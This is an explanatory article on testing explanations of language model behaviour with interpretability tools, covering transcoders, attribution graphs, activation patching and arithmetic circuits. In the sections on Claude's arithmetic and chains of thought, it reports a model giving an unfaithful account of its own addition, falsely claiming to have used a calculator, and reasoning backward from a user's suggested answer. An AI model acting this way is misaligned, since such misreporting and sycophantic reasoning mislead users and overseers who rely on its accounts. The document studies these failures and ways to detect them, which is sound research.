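# Testing explanations of language model behaviour against the model's internal features

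## What it takes to test an explanation inside a model

A folk explanation accounts for a language model's behaviour in the words people ordinarily use about each other, such as "it carried the one", "it did not recognise the name" or "it misread the sentence". Users and researchers offer such explanations, and a model will write one about itself on request. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, offers a way to check them. A researcher looks inside the model for the thing the explanation names, changes it, and sees whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

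Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The obvious explanation is that the model identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then recalled its capital. Another is that Dallas, Austin and the word "capital" often appeared close together in the training text, and the model memorised the association without using Texas as an intermediate step. Both processes produce "Austin", so the answer alone is not enough to determine which one the model used. Testing more prompts is only of limited help. If Oakland replaces Dallas, the model answers "Sacramento", which is equally consistent with two-step reasoning and with a large enough set of memorised associations.

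Asking the model does not help either, because its reply is a post hoc explanation, which a separate computation produces after the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, considers a case where the experimenter knows that a hint changed the model's answer, but the model's explanation leaves the hint out. The computation behind the explanation may never have used the hint, or it may have used the hint without the text mentioning it. The transcript looks the same in both cases. That an explanation sounds right also counts for little. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness and follow the usual definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the process that produced the output.

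Three kinds of claim are easy to confuse when testing an explanation. An observer may write that the model worked out the state first, which is a guess from outside. The model may write the same about itself, but its account is another output with its own causes. A researcher who has examined the model's internals may label one of its units "Texas" as a summary of the texts on which that unit is active. Most tests check an observer's or a model's account against units that researchers have labelled, so a bad label can make a good explanation fail or a bad one pass.

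### Where "Texas" could be

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as

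$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $l$ counts layers, $t$ counts tokens and $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. The plus signs matter most. No layer overwrites the vector; each one adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

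If the model does represent Texas on the way to "Austin", that representation is probably part of a residual stream vector at some token and layer. That part is hard to find. Single neurons are poor candidates because most respond to several unrelated things. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) mentions one that earlier researchers found active on sentences about song meanings, on objects in containers and on historical dates. The common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons.

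A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much wider network that researchers train to undo this spreading. Given an activation vector $x$ from the model, Hanna and Mueller's version computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers. ReLU sets every negative number in the list to zero. The decoder matrix $W_d$ then builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from whatever is left, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants that training also sets. Training minimises

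$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with the total activity in $f$, so training favours solutions that describe each input with a few active entries out of many thousands. Each entry of $f$ is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept. The matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call an entry a latent and cite it by layer and number. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the vector had dimensions, or 32,768 features at each site in the small model Pythia-70M.

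The reconstruction is never exact. Marks and colleagues write the activation as $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and found that the error $\epsilon$ accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in $x$. The features and their labels don't describe whatever the model does with this error.

The labels can also be unreliable. To name a feature, a researcher usually reads the snippets of text on which it is most active and looks at the tokens whose logits it raises. This works well for features that respond to or promote a single word, but less well in the middle of the model, where one would expect to find "Texas". One of the Michael Jordan features in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) was more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 neurons from each layer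 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured how much of each neuron's activity came from the preceding eight tokens. Those tokens explained much of the activity only in the first three layers, so a researcher who labels a later unit from the words around its peak activity may miss the cause.

A concept can also have no single feature of its own. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary of features grew. A failed search for the "Texas" feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model had no representation of Texas.

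### From features to a graph

An SAE describes a state of the model at one point. To test "first the state, then the capital", a researcher also needs to know how one state leads to the next, and in between sits an MLP whose thousands of neurons all respond nonlinearly. A transcoder is a way around the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues define it as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

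with the training loss

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\|_1$$

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target: it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, instead of reproducing the vector it receives. Its features are therefore pieces of a computation, and the link between two of them is simple. On the same token, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is the product of the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, and the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, which is the same for every prompt.

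The fixed part is the advantage over testing one input at a time. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would switch it on too, but the dot products give direct evidence on this. Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

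Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. When such a transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. That rate is impressive for so large a change but far too low for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct for the difference separately on each prompt.

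They run the original model on the prompt and record everything. At each layer and token they add back the gap between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version, as an error node. They also hold attention patterns, meaning how heavily each token draws on each earlier token, at the recorded values, and likewise the factors that rescale vectors between layers. The repaired model now gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt, and the direct effects of features on one another have become linear. That makes it possible to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

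$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

the activation of $s$ times the strength of all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. The weights coming into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps the nodes with most influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by a fifth. Researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes such as "Texas".

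Both repairs limit what the graph can explain. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph cannot be traced back past them. On a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Fixing the attention patterns leaves out why information moved. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers B, and the graph traces this to a feature that marks B as the correct option. The model picked out 1945 through its attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

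The replacement may also get the right numbers through the wrong steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same disturbances in the repaired model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the discrepancies compounded over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known circuit, the usual sparsity penalties can push the transcoder to rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. For the Dallas question, this bias would hide a real middle step, so a graph that does contain the middle step is somewhat more believable, though its shortcuts are somewhat less so. In any case, a graph is a hypothesis, and testing it means changing something in the original model.

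### Ablation, steering and patching

The crudest change is ablation, which sets a feature or a whole component to zero, or to its average over many texts, to see what the model can no longer do. Steering instead adds a chosen direction $d$ to the residual stream, $r \leftarrow r + \alpha d$, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher picks. This freedom is a problem because a large enough $\alpha$ pushes a feature outside the range of values it has on ordinary inputs. Che and Li (2026) warn in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that such a push may work through pathways the model does not normally use.

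Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching between two similar prompts that lead to different answers. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal value, and writes that value into the run on the other. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. If the patched run uses "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian translation finds where it handles the language. Ablation can't separate the two, because zeroing a component removes everything it carried. Prompts are also a better source of values than random noise. When Yeo and colleagues added noise to the input in a two-way choice, the model ended up giving both answers similar probabilities; when they replaced the decisive words instead, its preference switched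 cleanly to the other answer.

Patching runs in two directions. Copying a value from the clean run into the corrupted run is denoising, and it tests whether the value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run is noising, and it tests whether the value is necessary to keep the behaviour going. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. For denoising one converts it to a share of the total gap, as the patching experiments in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) do:

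$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an invented example, the clean prompt is about Dallas, the corrupted prompt is about Oakland, and the measure is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". The clean run gives 4 and the corrupted run gives −2. Copying the residual stream at the city's token, after some middle layer, from the Dallas run into the Oakland run raises the difference to 2.5. The recovered share is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so copying that one vector was enough to close three quarters of the gap between the two runs.

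The other routes may carry more than the remaining quarter. Suppose the reverse patch, from the Oakland run into the Dallas run, lowers the difference only from 4 to 3. Then removing the vector reduces the gap by only a sixth, although restoring it recovers three quarters. Heimersheim and Nanda explain such results with logic gates. If either of two components can do the job, as in an OR gate, restoring one is enough and removing one has little effect. If the job needs both, as in an AND gate, restoring one has little effect and removing one is enough to stop it. Real models have something like OR gates. When researchers knock out certain attention heads, backup heads take over, and one study found that they compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A model may therefore rely on a feature even if ablating it changes little.

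The score can mislead too. In the example, a patch that merely damaged the model and left it indifferent between the two cities would give a logit difference of 0. The formula would count that as a recovered share of 2/6, even though the patch carried no information about Texas. Looking at each logit separately catches this. Probabilities distort the score in a different way, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual questions and found that the same interventions made the last token of the subject look noticeably more important when scored by probability than by logit difference.

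Patching thousands of features one at a time is slow. Marks and colleagues define the indirect effect of a feature with activation $a$ on a measure $m$ as the change in $m$ when the feature takes the value it has on the other prompt, and then approximate that change with a gradient:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

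The gradient gives the slope of the measure with respect to the feature, and the bracket gives the distance the feature has to move. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the estimate for every feature at once. If there is no second prompt, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is zero and the size of the estimate is $a$ times the slope. The weak point is the assumption that the slope stays constant over that distance. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was too low in the earliest parts of Pythia-70M, and used slopes at ten points along the path instead, a method called integrated gradients.

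Ranking features this way leads to a circuit, a small set of features that between them produce the behaviour, and to a second meaning of "faithful" that has caused some confusion. Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average and compute

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ a model with everything averaged out. This is circuit faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the chosen features reproduce by themselves. On subject–verb agreement (is the next verb "is" or "are"?) fewer than 100 nodes gave most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to give half. The number is about the features only. A circuit can score 0.9 under a thoroughly wrong description of what its features mean.

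### An explanation that passes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this whole procedure to the Dallas explanation, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The attribution graph contained the middle step, with "Dallas" features feeding "Texas" features, although the prompt never mentions Texas. "Capital" features fed a group of "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both fed "say Austin". The graph also had a shortcut alongside the two steps.

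Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before intervening in the original model. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, barely changed "say a capital", and led the model to name the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" active. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that was not a capital. As the researchers point out, some of the agreement between the graph and the measured effects on features is guaranteed, because their technique holds activations in place up to a certain layer, and direct effects before that layer must match the graph. They give most weight to the effect on the model's output, which seems right.

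The researchers then took the group of "California" features from the prompt about Oakland and activated it on the Dallas prompt, while inhibiting the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento".

Replacing the state gives better evidence than any of the inhibitions. Many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely, but few would produce the capital of California while the prompt still asks about Dallas. If the answer came only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the state should not have changed it. The folk explanation names a step that has a counterpart inside the model, and changing that counterpart has the effect the explanation implies. A stronger version, that the model got to Austin only by those two steps, fails, though many people would give it without noticing the difference.

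A single prompt is a small, selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are from the successes. In the accompanying methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried the intervention at a range of layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists, but it makes the effect look larger.

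The Dallas result has held up well outside Anthropic. According to Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, several groups have rebuilt the method. An open library now produces attribution graphs for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Arora and colleagues describe very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, traced through plain MLP neurons without a transcoder. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 questions of the Dallas type for Gemma 2 2B, half with an American state as the middle step and half with a country, and had a language model group the features. The grouping included a group for the middle step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third the features were absent from the pruned graph. Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised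 that probability, including on questions that Gemma had been getting wrong.

### A ladder of claims

"The model answered Austin because it worked out Texas" is a much stronger claim than "the model has a Texas feature", and several claims fall between them in strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a specific run. Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature: association, control, sufficiency and use. Eftekharizadeh adds a control to each positive result. The following five rungs cover most of what matters for testing folk explanations.

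1. The concept is represented. Some feature or direction is active when the concept is in play, as the "Texas" features are on a prompt about Dallas. This is where many claims stop, and it is not much. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, has it as a coding rule that a feature description "does not establish a natural computational mechanism". A feature can match a concept almost perfectly and do nothing: in the toy models of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), 17 of 22 matched features had no causal effect when the SAE was poor, and 2 of 22 when it was well trained.

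2. The feature differs across the contrast set. A contrast set is a group of matched inputs that differ only in the property the explanation names, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" for grammatical number. "Texas" is active for Dallas and "California" for Oakland. A feature equally active on both might stand for American geography, or for questions about capitals, and could not explain why the answers differ.

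3. Editing the feature changes the behaviour. Ablation, steering and patching all belong here, and the Dallas inhibitions pass. But the researchers set the features to negative values, which the transcoder's own activation function never produces, so those inhibitions leave open what the features do at ordinary strength.

4. Values in the natural range suffice. Here the researcher gives the feature only a value that it has on a real, matched input, and asks how much of the difference in behaviour comes with it. Patel and colleagues get closer to this than the original experiment, since zero is the value a sparse feature has on most text. Doubling a feature may or may not stay within the range.

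5. The effect exceeds a null control. The researcher repeats the intervention with a feature or direction that carries no information about the property, for instance one fitted to shuffled labels, and counts only the excess. The swap to "Sacramento" has some of this protection built in, because a disturbance with no information about states has no particular reason to land on the capital of California. A fall in the probability of "Austin" has no such protection, and most published effects are of that less specific kind: some score went up or down by some amount, and without the null nobody can tell how much of the movement an arbitrary edit of the same size would have caused.

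## What Claude said about its arithmetic and what its features showed

Observers proposed the Dallas explanation, and tests supported most of it. In the same research, published in March 2025, Anthropic's researchers also checked Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic. They asked the model for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, every step is correct, and nothing in the text would make a reader doubt the explanation.

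### How the features reach 95

Addition is an unusually good subject for this work because researchers can describe a feature exactly. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid, with one square for each pair. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 appears as a lattice of dots. The plots also revealed mislabelled features. The researchers had looked at snippets of ordinary text and mistaken a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" for one representing sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next.

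In the attribution graph for 36+59, Lindsey and colleagues describe two main paths. One works with approximate size. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path works only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The methods paper also distinguishes a third path of intermediate precision. Neither main path determines the answer alone, since several numbers are near 92 and one in every ten numbers ends in 5. Features late in the model combine the two constraints and promote 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

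The lookup features look like an odd detour, since the model could apparently go straight from the two digits to their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show why it can't. Before the activation threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, $p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, as a detector of "the sum is 5" must be. Then the left side of the equation is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too, and the feature is also active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs a layer of features for particular combinations before it can have features for sums. The "ends in 5" features take input from the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on. In effect, the model has memorised the addition table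 for single digits, as most people have.

The researchers then inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model, as they had for Dallas. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path and left the "near 92" features mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though the same reasoning would give 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers. Suppressing the approximate-size features disrupted the size path but did not affect the last digits.

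### How much of the statement survives

The graph partly supports the model's first step. It shows 6 and 9 combining to give the last digit, 5, where the model wrote 15. But it has no feature for a carried 1 and no sum of 3, 5 and 1. The 9 in 95 comes from an estimate of the size of the whole sum. The order the model gave is also wrong, because column addition has to finish the ones before the tens, while the paths for the last digit and the estimate run in parallel.

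Carrying the 1 ordinarily means passing something from the ones to the tens. If that had happened here, disrupting the ones should have disrupted the tens, but the size features barely changed. One could still defend the statement by using "carrying" for whatever makes the first digit 9 and not 8. The size path does that, since an estimate near 92 already includes what the 6 and the 9 contribute. But under that definition, any process that gets the right answer carries the 1, including a calculator or a lucky guess.

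The altered answers do not prove that the model works out the tens without using the ones. The first digit stays at 9 when the answer becomes 98, but column addition would also give 98, because 9+9 carries a 1. A better test would replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 1 and 4, since both sums end in 5 but only 6+9 carries. If the model carries, the answer should drop to 85, and if the paths are separate, it should stay at 95.

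The graph above is for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", and the model might add differently in conversation. To check this, the researchers computed a second graph for the conversation in which the model gave its explanation, starting from its answer of 95, and found the same kinds of features.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever circuits produced them. This is plausible, but the graph starts from the answer rather than the explanation, so it doesn't show where the explanation came from.

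### From 1995 to 1998

The lookup feature is also active in texts where nobody would talk about carrying. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which an observation begins at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. Another is a list of academic citations that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which the model predicts was published in 1995. Journals often number their volumes by year, and the graph includes some features for journals founded around 1960 and others for journals founded in years ending in 0. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995.

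Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. As with the California swap, there is no particular reason to expect general damage to the model to produce this answer, which changes the last digit to 8 and keeps the other three. The swap is also the best evidence that the feature's label is right, because the new digit could be predicted from the label even in a text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

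### Three written calculations

Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so its written steps could be the computation that produces the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought from the same model.

In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8 and continued from there. In the attribution graph, features for the square root of 64 led to the 8, so the chain of thought was faithful in the relevant step.

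In the second example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it has no evident way to work out without tools. It wrote that it was using a calculator and gave a number. The model had no calculator, so we can tell that this statement is false without looking at its features. The graph also showed no sign of any real calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

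The third problem used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and got 4. The graph showed that the model had derived the 0.8 from the user's answer, so that the next step would give 4. Features for "4" and for dividing by 5 fed a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which fed "say 8".

The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a checker who recomputed that step would have passed it. The fault is in how Claude got the number, which a checker can't tell from whether the number is correct.

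The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting each group of features in turn, and each time the features further along the path became less active. Inhibiting "say 8" or "4/5 = 0.8" made answers beginning with 8 less likely, and inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. Suppressing features gives weaker evidence than swapping them.

The other test varied the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's chain of thought consistently ended at the number the user had proposed. On the square root problem, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. This experiment is the more convincing of the two, and it needs no access to the model's features. It shows that the suggestion determined the model's conclusion on the cosine problem but not on the square root problem. The graph adds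 the intermediate step, a division by 5 that the model never wrote down.

The comparison is limited because the two problems differ in difficulty as well as in how faithful the model's explanations are. The results could mean simply that the model calculates when it can and borrows an answer when it can't. The researchers also chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor reading thousands of chains of thought would not have.

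### How much a missing path proves

Conclusions based on paths missing from the graph, such as the carry or a real cosine calculation, are much weaker than those based on paths it contains, such as the division by 5, because the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph for the cosine problem leaves out a central step. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not show why the model attended to the user's answer.

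If the graph often misses calculations that the model performs, a calculation's absence from the graph is only weak evidence that the model didn't perform it. For a rough estimate, suppose the graph reveals a calculation with probability $q$ when the model performs it, and never shows one that the model didn't perform. Then a graph without the calculation multiplies the odds against it by $1/(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.25, this factor is 1.33, and someone who began with even odds should be only 57 per cent confident that there was no calculation. If $q$ is 0.9, the factor is 10 and the confidence is 91 per cent.

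The addition case probably belongs nearer the second figure. The graph there contains another process that is enough to produce 95, and changing that process had roughly the predicted effects, which leaves less for an unseen carry to explain. The guessed cosine is nearer the first. The researchers have only a graph that shows no calculation, and they say the model could be doing something they can't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines. They are equally cautious about safety audits, saying that people should be only slightly reassured if current methods find nothing wrong with a model.

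### Circles, helices and carries in other models

If other language models turned out to add in a completely different way, one might suspect that the lookup features were an artefact of the transcoder. The best-known alternative account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who studied three mid-sized models. They found that these models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which winds round several circles of different periods while also moving along a line. To add, the models use what the authors call the Clock algorithm. On a circle of period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/T$, and adding two numbers means adding their angles:

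$$\frac{2\pi a}{T} + \frac{2\pi b}{T} = \frac{2\pi (a+b)}{T}$$

For 36+59, the circle of period 10 puts 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, the two add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95. That circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise confuses 95 with 94 or 96, and the circles with shorter periods are needed to tell them apart.

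This is very close to what Claude's features do. The circle of period 10 carries the same information as the "ends in 5" features, and the large circle and the line carry roughly the same information as "near 92". Ameisen and colleagues also take this view, and point out that some of their important features have activity plots like those of the neurons in the helix study. They broadly agree with Nikankin and colleagues too, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each favour some answers. The helix and feature accounts differ in places. Some of Claude's features respond to sums that begin with particular digits, which a few waves can't describe well, and some of the roughly periodic features may be by-products of the circles with no role of their own. The two accounts don't conflict about carrying, since each circle does its own sum and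 nothing passes from the ones to the tens.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the circles in Llama 3.1 8B further, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Its activations also represent the months in a circle, so it would be natural to explain the answer as a move of six places round the circle from August to February, but that explanation is wrong.

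The evidence for this comes from patching. The researchers first searched for small parts of the residual stream that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result. At the last token, the two inputs are separate just before the layer 18 MLP, and the result is present just after it. They then copied the result from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February", with about its normal accuracy on such questions. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, produced 14. Such patches gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, if the model's odd answer of 114 is counted as correct, and never gave a month. They also kept 9 and 21 apart, which a model that worked only on the circle of months could not have done, because both numbers correspond to September.

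At layer 18, the sum appears on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal addition rather than a twelve-month year. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 help determine whether the answer is odd or even. Without them, the model assigned more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

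The researchers also steered the circles directly, but had to enlarge them to ten times their natural size to do so. For this reason, they call their story "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study. The patching results use values from real prompts, so they don't have this weakness and should count for more.

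None of this means that language models never carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. Qwen writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so for each digit it needs to know what the columns to the right will contribute before it has written them. The researchers call this quantity the carry potential:

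$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. The true carry is $\Phi_p$ rounded down. In 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

A simple classifier could read the carry from the model's last layer with 96.8 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model represents the carry separately, because the column's own sum (98.6 per cent) and the digit the model is about to write (98.8 per cent) can also be read from that layer, and those two determine the carry. The steering experiment is also inconclusive. The researchers moved last-layer activations from the average for "4, with a carry of 1" towards the average for "5, with a carry of 2", and the model switched from writing 4 to writing 5.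 But pushing activations towards states in which the model writes 5 would have that effect whether or not the model uses a carry.

The pattern of errors is better evidence. The model's mistakes cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number and nearly vanish halfway between, as expected if the model estimates the potential with a little noise and then rounds down. The fitted noise is about 0.05. So "it got the carry wrong" is quite a good explanation when Qwen's answer is off by one in a single digit. Even then, the model seems to carry a running estimate of size, more like Claude's "near 92" than the 1 that children write above the next column.

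### Turning graphs into detectors

Reading graphs by hand is slow, and Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, so that a classifier could recognise them. Several groups have since tried something similar, though most have looked for incorrect reasoning, which is easier to label than unfaithful reasoning.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, replaced the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of the model's chains of thought. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether the step was correct. The steps came from logical (Boolean) expressions, arithmetic expressions, and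 GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. They report that the graph-based classifier scored higher than every alternative on all three sets. Its lead in percentage points was largest on Boolean expressions and nearly as large on arithmetic.

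The detector is not yet accurate enough for practical use. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, it would have to flag 37 per cent of the correct ones in arithmetic and almost 80 per cent in GSM8K. It also did poorly on types of problem it had not been trained on. It scored 57 when trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, and 46, slightly worse than guessing, when trained on GSM8K and tested on Boolean expressions. Training on all three sets together restored most of the performance. The shape of the graph also mattered less than the method's name suggests, since removing the measures of connectivity lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9.

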